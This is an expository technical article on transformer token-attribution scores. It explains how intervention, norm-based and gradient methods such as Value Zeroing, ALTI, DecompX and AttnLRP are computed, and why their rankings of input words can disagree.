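# Agreement between intervention, norm-based and gradient token-attribution scores

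## What a token-attribution score is and how two scores are compared

A token-attribution score measures how much one word of an input matters to what a language model computes from that input. For example, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words around them, might have to choose between "do" and "does" to fill the gap in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". The correct form is "do" because the subject, "pictures", is plural. "Pictures" is called the cue word because it determines the correct form. The noun nearest the gap, "Martha", is singular and would call for "does". It is called an attractor, a nearby word with the wrong grammatical number that can mislead the model.

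The sentence comes from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which introduced a score called Value Zeroing, reports that the masked model BERT chose the right form in 96% of a set of agreement sentences like this one, and in 99% after extra training on the task. A correct answer does not show which word produced it. The model may have used "pictures", or it may favour "do" before "not" regardless of the subject. Attribution scores are meant to distinguish these cases, but different ways of computing them often rank the words of one sentence differently.

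### How a transformer processes the sentence

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the standard version of BERT), each of which updates them. A token's representation at a given layer is its vector after that layer's update.

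Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. From each token's vector the model computes a query, a key and a value, using learned matrices. To update the [MASK] position, it takes the dot product of the [MASK] query with the key of every token, divides by the square root of the number of dimensions, and applies the softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. These are the attention weights. The result is a weighted sum of the value vectors:

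z_i = Σ_j α_ij · v_j

where i is the position under update, α_ij is the attention weight on token j, and v_j is the value vector of token j. Queries and keys therefore decide how much to take from each token, and the value is what actually arrives. BERT runs 12 of these computations, called heads, side by side in every layer, and a further matrix combines their outputs.

A residual connection adds the attention output to the old vector, so the [MASK] position keeps what it already held. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Next, a feed-forward network, made of two matrices with a non-linear function between them, transforms each position separately. It has its own residual connection and normalisation. Most of the parameters of a BERT-style model are in these feed-forward networks.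 Newer models normalise before each block instead of after it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

BERT is an encoder, so every position can use the words to its left and right. In decoder-only models such as GPT and Llama, a position can use only itself and earlier positions, and the model predicts the next token. In the example, a decoder-only model therefore has to choose between "do" and "does" at the position of "Martha", the last token before the verb, without access to "not disgust Anne". The target token, the position whose representation or prediction a score explains, is then the attractor itself.

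### Representation and output

"Which word did the model rely on?" can mean two things. It can mean how much each token contributed to the [MASK] representation at a particular layer, such as layer 6. Context mixing is the process by which information from other tokens enters a representation at a given layer. A context-mixing score gives a table for each layer, with a row for every target token and a column for every token that might have contributed to it. The question can also mean how much each token contributed to the model's final preference for "do", which requires one number per input token, covering the whole model.

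A token's score for one layer can differ from its score for the final output without either being wrong. Suppose that in layer 3 the information that "pictures" is plural passes into the position of "of", and that in layer 6 it passes from there to the [MASK] position. A correct score for layer 6 would be high for "of" and low for "pictures", while a correct score for the final output would be high for "pictures", where the information started. A token can also score high for a layer and low for the output. For example, the [MASK] representation might take in a good deal from "disgust", which helps to show that a verb phrase follows, even though "disgust" has no bearing on the choice between "do" and "does".

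Researchers usually combine the layer tables into a single list using rollout, which multiplies the tables together layer by layer. Ferrando and colleagues note that rollout has been criticized for its simplistic assumptions, so a poor whole-model result may be due to rollout rather than the layer scores.

A score for the output also needs a stated alternative. "Do" shares probability with every other token in the vocabulary, including "did" and "could", which would fit just as well. A score for "do" alone therefore mixes grammatical number with tense and meaning. Comparing "do" directly with "does" removes most of the effect of tense and meaning. The Value Zeroing experiments calculated probabilities over only these two forms when measuring the effect of blanking out a word.

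### The families of scores

Intervention scores measure the effect of changing the input or the model's computation. Blanking out a word changes the input, attention knockout blocks attention from one position to another, and Value Zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero in one layer. Norm-based scores, such as Attn-norm, GlobEnc and ALTI, measure the size or position of the vector that a token adds to the target's representation, without changing the model. Gradient scores use the derivative of an output with respect to a token's vector, which is the rate at which the output would change if that vector changed slightly. Some multiply the derivative by the vector itself.

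This grouping by technique differs from a grouping by whether scores concern representations or output. In their tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (2024), Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues group Value Zeroing with the norm-based scores because both measure context mixing. They group gradients with word removal as methods that apply to almost any neural network.

### Rank correlation

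The scores come in different units. One may be a distance between vectors and another a drop in probability, so researchers often compare only the order in which two scores place the tokens. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. The following table gives invented scores for five words of the example, with ranks in brackets.

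| Token | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| pictures | 0.90 (1) | 0.86 (1) | 0.04 (2) |
| Martha | 0.04 (2) | 0.02 (5) | 0.90 (1) |
| not | 0.03 (3) | 0.03 (4) | 0.03 (3) |
| disgust | 0.02 (4) | 0.04 (3) | 0.02 (4) |
| Anne | 0.01 (5) | 0.05 (2) | 0.01 (5) |

Scores A and B both suggest that the model used "pictures" and hardly anything else. But their rank differences are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, so the squares add up to 20 and ρ is exactly 0. Score C points to the attractor, which would mean that the model was relying on the wrong noun. Yet A and C differ only by a swap of two neighbouring ranks, so their ρ is 0.9. ρ is therefore much lower for the trivial disagreement between A and B than for the serious one between A and C.

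This happens because ranks discard the distances between scores. In most sentences a few tokens matter and the rest have scores close to zero, so tiny differences determine the order of most of the list. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give a toy case with seven words in which both scores put "great" far ahead of everything else. Kendall's τ, a related measure that counts the pairs of tokens placed in opposite orders, is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. They recommend Pearson for this reason. In the table above, it gives 0.998 for A and B and −0.21 for A and C, which is much closer to what a reader would conclude. However, one very large score can determine almost the whole result.

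Noise in the ranking of unimportant words does not explain all the low correlations in the literature. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, show a movie-review sentence where nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" but the average τ is only 0.01. This looks like the same noise, but they also calculated Pearson correlations across their experiments and got similar results. If unimportant words were the only cause, they should lower every correlation about equally. But in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), gradient and word-removal scores agreed with each other clearly better than either agreed with attention weights on all but one dataset. A low rank correlation is therefore weak evidence by itself, and it helps to know whether the top-ranked tokens also differ.

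### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing ground truth

Even a perfect correlation shows only that two scores are alike, and both could be wrong. To judge whether a score is good, researchers need to decide which quality they are checking and have a reference measure to check it against.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. A score that puts all its weight on "pictures" is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, but it is unfaithful if the model answered "do" by default. Jacovi and Goldberg consider explanations that are plausible but unfaithful the most dangerous kind. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will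 reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model produced it.

There are no known correct answers against which to check a score's faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply them, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, most often by removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how much the prediction changes. But a sentence with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may be reacting to the damage rather than to the loss of a particular word. The problem persists with newer models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that can vary between tasks and models.

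Plausibility is hard to measure by asking people, because they rarely have a full ranking of the words in mind. Neely and colleagues observe that annotators can pick out a few strongly positive or negative words in a film review but may be unsure how to order the others. When two words together create a contradiction, it is unclear which should count as more important.

Sentences with a known cue word avoid some of these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against testing faithfulness with labels that people provide, because such labels reflect what a model should do. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes the opposite view for agreement sentences, because the cue word is the only source of the necessary information. This argument seems fair when the model is right 99% of the time on both singular and plural cases, since a default preference for one form could not produce that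 accuracy on both. However, it is stronger for the model's output than for a single layer. The model must get the number from "pictures" somewhere, but the grammar does not determine the layer where this happens or the positions that the information passes through.

Researchers also disagree about what it means when two scores differ. Jukić and colleagues hold that a trained model can have only one ranking of the words behind a decision, so if two scores differ, at least one is unfaithful. Neely and colleagues doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. Their doubt is clearly justified when the scores are used to answer different questions, one about a layer and one about the output. The argument of Jukić and colleagues is stronger when both scores are meant to explain why the model chose "do" over "does", at least where they rank different words first. Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful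 a score is for a particular task or kind of input, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

### Why raw attention weights were not enough

The simplest attribution score is the attention weight, which researchers read for some years as a measure of importance. Jain and Wallace tested this on recurrent networks (an older design that processes words in order) with an attention layer on top. The weights agreed only modestly with gradient scores (τ of about 0.4 on short movie reviews). Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones without changing the prediction. In one negative review, they moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the model's output stayed at 0.01.

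Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights, because the trained model would not have computed those weights itself. They argued that attention can be one explanation among several. They trained whole models to produce different weights, then used the original and altered weights to guide a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On long film reviews, the simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the altered ones, so the weights do contain information about which words matter. Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention weights predict importance noisily and are not a fail-safe guide to it.

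A more basic objection for transformers follows from the sum given earlier. A token contributes its attention weight times its transformed value vector, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that BERT routinely gives large weights to such vectors. Its separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives very large weights but contributes little, and the rank correlation between that token's weight and its vector's size is −0.69.

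Recent work on decoder-only models supports the same conclusion. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, directed 16–24% more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, and found no effect on the predictions of GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2 model. They confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances, but the null results concern longer ones, which makes the test less decisive. The objection from the formula, that attention weights leave out the value vectors, the residual connection and the feed-forward network, does not depend on this test. Norm-based scores and Value Zeroing began as attempts to include some or all of these components.

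## How each score is computed

Within a layer, most of the scores start from the same object, the vector that one token adds to another through attention. Let x_j be the vector of token j as it enters the layer. With α_ij^h for the attention weight and v_j^h for the value vector in head h, and W_O^h for that head's part of the matrix that combines the heads, position i receives from token j:

t_ij = Σ_h α_ij^h · v_j^h · W_O^h

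With LN₁ and LN₂ for the two normalisations and FFN for the feed-forward network, the rest of a BERT-style layer is:

a_i = LN₁(x_i + Σ_j t_ij)

y_i = LN₂(a_i + FFN(a_i))

Here a_i is the output of the attention block and y_i is the output of the whole layer. The formulas leave out the biases, constant vectors that the model adds at several points. Below, c_ij is the score of token j for target i in one layer, and c_j is the score of input token j for the model's output o, which is usually a logit or the difference between two logits. A logit is the number the model gives a word before the softmax turns it into a probability.

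### Interventions on the model and on the input

Value Zeroing deletes t_ij and measures how far the layer's output moves. Suppose the aim is to score "pictures" for the [MASK] position in layer 6. The procedure first runs the sentence through the model as usual and stores the vectors that enter layer 6. It then computes layer 6 again with a zero vector in place of the value vector of "pictures" in every head. The queries and keys stay as they were, so the attention weights do not change. The residual connection, the feed-forward network and both normalisations then work on the reduced sum and produce a second vector for the [MASK] position, y_i^¬j. The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is zero when they point in the same direction:

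c_ij = 1 − cos(y_i^¬j, y_i)

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also tested Euclidean distance and a distance based on rank correlation, and the pattern of scores stayed the same. The method zeroes only the token's value because removing the token's whole vector would also change its query and key. That would shift all the attention weights, and the score would then reflect both the shift and the loss of the token's content.

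The residual connection still carries x_i, so the [MASK] vector keeps any information it took from "pictures" in layers 1 to 5. A Value Zeroing score therefore measures only what the vector receives in the layer being tested. The score is also a distance, so it cannot be negative and does not show whether "pictures" favoured "do" or "does".

Attention knockout acts one step earlier, before the softmax. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced it to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). Decoder-only models already stop each position from attending to later words by adding −∞ to the corresponding dot products of queries and keys. Knockout adds −∞ for one more pair of positions, in all heads. The exponential of −∞ is zero, so α_ij becomes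 zero, and the softmax spreads its total of one over the remaining tokens:

α_ik becomes α_ik / (1 − α_ij) for every other token k

If a head gives token j a weight of 0.6, removing j and renormalizing the attention weights multiplies every other token's contribution in that head by 2.5. Value Zeroing leaves those contributions unchanged.

Geva and colleagues blocked groups of positions, such as all the tokens of the subject "Beats Music", and measured the relative change in the probability of the predicted word. They did this over a window of neighbouring layers (9 of the 48 in GPT-2 and 5 of the 28 in GPT-J), because information blocked in only one layer could cross in the next. Blocking the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. But knockout only tests the direct route between two positions. Information that moved from the subject to a third position before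 the window can still reach the last position from there, so the model may have used the subject even if the effect is small.

Blank-out leaves the model alone and changes the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct class w:

c_j = p(w | x) − p(w | x without j)

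The score is negative if the correct answer becomes more likely without the word, as might happen with an attractor such as "Martha". For choices between two forms, *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) used a contrastive version, which takes the drop in the model's output for the correct form and subtracts the drop for the wrong one. If the outputs are logits, this ranks the words of a sentence in the same order as the drop in a probability calculated over the two forms alone, because that probability always rises with the difference between the two logits. But the sizes of the scores differ. When the model is very confident, a large fall in the logit difference may barely change the probability.

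### Norm-based scores for one layer

Attn-norm is the length of the vector that Value Zeroing deletes:

c_ij = ‖t_ij‖

Kobayashi and colleagues defined Attn-norm in 2020 for single heads and showed that it also works for all the heads of a layer together. The layer version sums the heads first, so opposite vectors from two heads cancel out. How much Attn-norm differs from plain attention weights depends on how much the value vectors vary in length after the output matrix transforms them. In BERT these lengths are typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times their average. They are also greater for rarer words (the rank correlation between length and frequency rank is 0.75), while attention weights are almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). Attn-norm therefore gives common words less credit than attention weights do.

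Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation from the attention output, the first step of a layer, to the end of the attention block. The residual connection only adds x_i to the target's contribution to itself. Let u_ij be t_ij for every token j other than the target i, and t_ii + x_i for the target.

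Layer normalisation takes more care. Subtracting the mean splits cleanly between tokens, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The standard deviation does not split in this way. But after a normal run of the model it is a known number, s_i, so the method divides each token's part by that same number:

a_ij = γ₁ ⊙ (u_ij − mean(u_ij)) / s_i

c_ij = ‖a_ij‖

where γ₁ is the learned scale of the first normalisation and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors a_ij add up exactly to a_i, apart from biases. This does not mean that the model would have produced a_i minus a_ij without token j, because the standard deviation would then have been different.

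Kobayashi and colleagues compared the length of the combined vector that a position receives from other tokens with the length of the part that comes from the position itself. In BERT, other tokens made up 85.2% of the total when they counted attention alone, but only 18.8% when they added the residual connection and the normalisation. They concluded that each attention block mostly preserves a token's vector. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the ratio treats all of x_i as the target's own, although after the first layer x_i already contains information from other words. The objection seems right. A ratio of 18.8% means that little new mixing happens in a typical layer, but the vector may already have stopped being mainly about the target's own word.

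GlobEnc goes on to the second residual connection and normalisation. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, could not split the feed-forward network between tokens, because its activation function is non-linear. Applying such a function to a sum gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding up the results. They left the term FFN(a_i) out and sent a_ij straight on to the second normalisation:

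c_ij = ‖γ₂ ⊙ (a_ij − mean(a_ij)) / s′_i‖

Here s′_i is the standard deviation of a_i + FFN(a_i), and Modarressi and colleagues note that the feed-forward network keeps some influence through it. However, s′_i is the same for every token j, so it can make all the scores for one target larger or smaller but cannot change their order. The feed-forward network therefore has no effect on GlobEnc's ranking within a layer.

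ALTI uses the vectors a_ij of the attention block but measures their position instead of their length. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had two objections to the Euclidean norm. It ignores direction, so a long vector scores highly even if it points away from the output. It also squares every entry, and a few dimensions of these models have such large values that they dominate the result. ALTI uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, which the notation ‖·‖₁ stands for below:

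c_ij = max(0, ‖a_i‖₁ − ‖a_i − a_ij‖₁) / N_i

N_i is the sum of the numerator over all tokens, so the scores for one target add up to one. A vector close to a_i receives a high score. A zero vector is ‖a_i‖₁ away from a_i and receives zero. A vector pointing the opposite way is even farther away, and the formula sets its score to zero too. ALTI therefore cannot distinguish a token that adds nothing from one that counteracts the result. Like the 2021 score, it does not include the feed-forward network.

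### Adding the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network processes each position separately, but it still affects how tokens mix because a_i already contains parts from many tokens, and the network can strengthen one part and weaken another. The difficulty is the activation function g, which acts on one number at a time. We write q for this number and q_j for the part of it that comes from token j.

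*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) replaces g with a straight line from the origin to the point that the model reached. The line's slope is g(q)/q, so each part q_j becomes q_j · g(q)/q, and the parts still add up to the correct output, g(q). Suppose that g is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and that "pictures" contributes 3 and "Martha" −1. The total is 2, so the slope is 1 and both parts pass through unchanged. If "Martha" contributed −4 instead, the total would be −1 and the output 0, so both parts would become 0. "Martha" would then receive no score at this unit, even though it switched the unit off.

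*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) handles the activation function with Integrated Gradients, described below, using zero as the starting point. Since g depends only on the total q, the integral equals q_j · g(q)/q, so the two methods divide the activation function in the same way, although they are described differently. The paper then measures the length of each token's vector at the end of the layer, which gives one table per layer. It also measures how much the feed-forward network changes the table, as one minus the rank correlation between the tables before and after the network. The average change was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2, but it was larger in particular layers, such as layers 9 to 11 of BERT, so leaving the network out is a fair approximation only in some layers.

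### Rollout and the whole model

The following invented scores, for a model with two layers and three tokens, illustrate what rollout does when it multiplies the layer tables. Each row shows what one position takes from the others.

| Target | from "pictures" | from "of" | from [MASK] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "pictures" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "of" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Layer 1, [MASK] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
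| Layer 2, [MASK] | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In layer 2 the [MASK] position takes most from "of". But after layer 1 the vector at "of" consists mostly of information from "pictures". Three paths lead from the input word "pictures" to the final [MASK] vector. One stays at the position of "pictures" until layer 2 (1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10), one goes through "of" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), and one enters the [MASK] position in layer 1 and stays there (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04). They add up to 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.24 for "of" and 0.32 for [MASK] itself, so "pictures" comes first for the whole model although it comes last in layer 2. Summing over paths in this way is the same as matrix multiplication:

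R = C² · C¹

where C¹ and C² are the full tables of layers 1 and 2. A deeper model has one more factor for each layer.

Abnar and Zuidema applied rollout to attention weights averaged over the heads. To represent the residual connection, they replaced each table A with 0.5A + 0.5I, where the identity matrix I represents each token keeping its own vector. The weight of 0.5 on A is far more than the 18.8% that Kobayashi and colleagues later measured for the share of other tokens. GlobEnc and ALTI do not need fixed weights because their scores already include the residual connection. Value Zeroing leaves the residual connection in place when it deletes a value vector, so its tables do not measure that path, and the rollout result depends on whether the identity matrix is added.

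Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow from each input token. They warned that in decoder-only models both rollout and flow favour the first words of a text, because every later position can draw on them. Rollout also assumes that each vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout results as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden vectors change.

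DecompX avoids rollout by keeping the vectors. It writes every vector in the model as a sum over the input tokens:

x_i = Σ_k x_i[k]

where x_i[k] is the part of position i that comes from input token k. In the first layer the whole vector of each position belongs to its own token. Attention, normalisation and the feed-forward network then transform the parts exactly as described above, and the result is the starting point for the next layer. Suppose that "Martha" reaches the [MASK] position by two routes and that the two vectors point in opposite directions. They cancel in DecompX, as they do in the model, but rollout has already reduced each of them to a positive number and adds the numbers up.

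Modarressi and colleagues also divided the biases among the tokens, giving a larger share to tokens whose vectors are long and lie along the same line as the bias. Finally, they passed the parts through the classification head, the small network that turns the last representation into a score for each class. Each token then has a positive or negative number for each class, and these numbers add up to the model's score for that class. DecompX grew out of the norm-based scores, but it doesn't need a norm at the end, so its result is a signed contribution to the output.

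### ALTI-Logit

ALTI-Logit attributes a single logit in a decoder-only model. In these models every block adds its output to a running sum at each position. The final vector at the last position, T, is therefore the original word vector x_T⁰ plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added. The logit of a word w is the dot product of this final vector with a learned vector U_w, so it splits up in the same way:

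logit_w = x_T⁰ · U_w + Σ_l Σ_j t_Tj^l · U_w + Σ_l f_T^l · U_w

where l runs over the layers and f_T^l is the output of the feed-forward network in layer l. The middle terms show how far the vector from position j raised or lowered the logit of w in each layer.

By the middle of the model, however, the vector at position j is a mixture of several input tokens. Ferrando and colleagues divide its effect among them with ALTI tables, which they roll out up to the layer below. In their example, the vectors at two positions raise a logit by 10 and 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The word's final score is the sum of these amounts over all layers. To explain a choice between two words, they subtract the score for one from the score for the other. After "A report about the Impressionists", for instance, GPT-2 gives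 "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1.

ALTI-Logit does not trace the feed-forward terms back to the input, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. If a feed-forward network at the last position turns the information "plural subject" into a higher logit for "do", none of the words gets credit for that increase. Arras and colleagues also extended the method to Llama models, but not to BERT, where the normalisation comes after each block and the formula would need a substantial redesign.

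### Gradients

The derivative of o with respect to a token's input vector x_j is itself a vector, written ∇_j o, with one entry per dimension. The gradient norm reduces it to its length:

c_j = ‖∇_j o‖

Some researchers use the Euclidean length of the gradient, and others sum the absolute values of its entries. Either way, the score measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in x_j. It has no sign, and it does not measure how much x_j contributed to the output.

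Gradient×input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of x_j. Researchers use this name for scores that then reduce the products to one number in different ways. Modarressi and colleagues took the norm in the GlobEnc experiments, while Arras and colleagues added the products up, which gives a dot product:

norm version: c_j = ‖∇_j o ⊙ x_j‖

signed version: c_j = ∇_j o · x_j

If the two products are 3 and −3, their norm is about 4.2 but the dot product is 0. The dot product is a linear estimate of how much o would fall if x_j were replaced with a zero vector, so it approximates blank-out with a zero vector while using less computation. The norm has no such interpretation, and the two can hardly count as the same score. Ferrando and colleagues used the norm and a third version, the mean of the absolute products, when they tested ALTI.

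The same formulas work for the vectors in any layer, not just the input. Taking the derivative of one token's vector with respect to another token's vector in the layer below gives a context-mixing table. This takes a lot of computation because the derivative is a large matrix for every pair of tokens. Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to do this for 256 short film reviews, compared with five seconds for all their attention-based and norm-based tables together.

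An ordinary gradient can be close to zero even when a word mattered, if the output has levelled off. Integrated Gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input b to the real input x:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇_j o(b + λ(x − b)) dλ

The entries for all tokens add up to o(x) − o(b), a property called completeness. In practice the integral is approximated by a sum over discrete steps, and according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of it. There is no agreed baseline for text. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 steps and replaced every ordinary word with the vector for [MASK]. Their scores therefore explain the difference in output between the sentence and its masked version, and a different baseline would change the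 comparison. Many studies also take the norm of each token's entries, which removes the sign and loses completeness.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it does not follow a path. It runs the model on both and propagates the differences through the network in a single backward pass (*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, 2017). At an activation function, its basic rule replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, so a signal gets through even where the gradient is zero. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs (*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, 2021).

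### LRP and AttnLRP

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the output o and passes it backwards, so that each step of the network divides what it receives among its inputs. The amounts are called relevance. In a linear layer, an input z_p receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to each output z_q:

R_p = Σ_q (z_p · w_pq / z_q) · R_q

where w_pq is the weight between them. (In practice a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) An activation function passes its relevance on unchanged. For normalisation, LRP treats the standard deviation as a constant, as the norm-based scores do.

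Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies the attention weight by the value vector, and both depend on the input. Standard LRP treats the weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value. Queries and keys then receive none, so a word gets no score for affecting where the model attended. AttnLRP, a 2024 variant, splits the relevance equally between the weight and the value, then uses gradient×input to pass the weight's half through the softmax to the queries and keys. Arras and colleagues note that this softmax step does not preserve the total relevance, which they consider justified because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

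Both variants are equivalent to gradient×input with some of the derivatives changed:

c_j = x_j · ∇̃_j o

where ∇̃ is the modified gradient. To treat a quantity as constant, the program simply stops the gradient from flowing through it, and the model's outputs remain the same. The halving has a simple explanation in these terms. For a product α · v, gradient×input gives α · v to the weight and again α · v to the value, which counts the product twice, and AttnLRP corrects this by halving both. Arras and colleagues proved the equivalence and found that their version of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that applies each rule separately. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same formulation to score the inputs of forecasting models in one backward pass.

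The LRP rule for activation functions is equivalent to a slope of g(q)/q, the same line that DecompX uses. DecompX also treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants. Without biases, DecompX and standard LRP must therefore give each token the same score for a class, because both multiply its input vector by the same series of fixed matrices, although DecompX works forwards and LRP backwards. The boundary between norm-based and gradient scores is thus less sharp than you would expect from their names. The two methods' scores differ when biases are included, because DecompX divides the biases among the tokens, while LRP lets them absorb some of the relevance.

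### Assumptions and costs

Holding a quantity constant means keeping its value from the normal run, even though it would change if the token were absent. Gradient norm and gradient×input hold nothing constant in this sense, but they describe the model's behavior only for very small changes to the actual input.

The amount of computation depends mainly on whether a method needs a separate run for every token. Value Zeroing recomputes each layer once per token, and each run gives that token's scores for all targets. This takes about as much computation as 20 extra forward passes for a 20-token sentence, and about 1,000 for a 1,000-token prompt. Blank-out takes about the same amount. In the table, n is the number of tokens and m is the number of steps in Integrated Gradients.

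| Score | What it explains | What it holds constant or leaves out | Sign | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | Target's vector after one layer | Attention weights and the layer's input | No | 1 forward pass, then every layer again n times |
| Attention knockout | Output probability | Nothing after the blocked step | Yes | 1 forward pass, plus 1 for each blocked group and window |
| Blank-out | Output probability or logit | Nothing, but the input is altered | Yes | n + 1 forward passes |
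| Attn-norm | Attention output in one layer | Attention weights; leaves out the rest of the layer | No | 1 forward pass |
| Norm with residual and first normalisation | Output of the attention block | Attention weights and standard deviation; leaves out the feed-forward network | No | 1 forward pass |
| GlobEnc | Final representation, by rollout | Attention weights and standard deviations; leaves out the feed-forward term | No | 1 forward pass and rollout |
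| ALTI | Final representation, by rollout | Attention weights and standard deviation; leaves out the feed-forward network | No | 1 forward pass and rollout |
| Norm with feed-forward network (2024) | Target's vector after one layer | Attention weights and standard deviations; divides activations by Integrated Gradients | No | 1 forward pass with extra calculations |
| DecompX | Score of each class | Attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes | Yes | 1 forward pass that carries n vectors per position |
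| ALTI-Logit | Logit or logit difference | Attention weights and standard deviations; does not trace feed-forward outputs | Yes | 2 forward passes |
| Gradient norm | Sensitivity of the output | Nothing | No | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient×input | Straight-line estimate of a token's effect (signed version) | Nothing | Dot product yes, norm no | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Difference from the output for a baseline | Nothing, but depends on the baseline | Yes, unless reduced by a norm | m forward and m backward passes |
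| DeepLIFT | Difference from the output for a reference | Slopes between reference and input | Yes | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| LRP | Logit or logit difference | Attention weights, standard deviations and activation slopes | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| AttnLRP | Logit or logit difference | Standard deviations and activation slopes | Yes | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |

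## Why the formulas can rank the same words differently

The scores can disagree even with a single attention head and three words. Suppose the [MASK] position attends only to words A, B and C. The vectors have two dimensions, the residual connection contributes (1, 0), and the logit of the correct form is the first coordinate of the resulting vector. The example omits normalisation and the feed-forward network so that the numbers are easy to check by hand.

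| Word | Attention weight | Transformed value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 8) | (0, 0.8) |

In this section, v_j is the transformed value, which is the value vector after the output matrix is applied. Word j's contribution is its attention weight times v_j. The contributions and the residual add up to (1.9, 0.8), so the logit is 1.9. The scores are as follows.

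| Score | A | B | C | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Gradient norm, with respect to v_j | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Attn-norm | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | C |
| Value Zeroing | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.078 | C |
| Gradient×input | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | B |
| Attention knockout (drop in logit) | −0.6 | 0.47 | −0.1 | B |

The gradient norm equals the attention weight, because a one-unit change in the first coordinate of v_j changes the logit by α_j. Gradient×input multiplies that weight by the first coordinate of v_j, which is zero for C, so C scores zero. Value Zeroing sets C's value vector to zero, which changes the output from (1.9, 0.8) to (1.9, 0). The cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.922.

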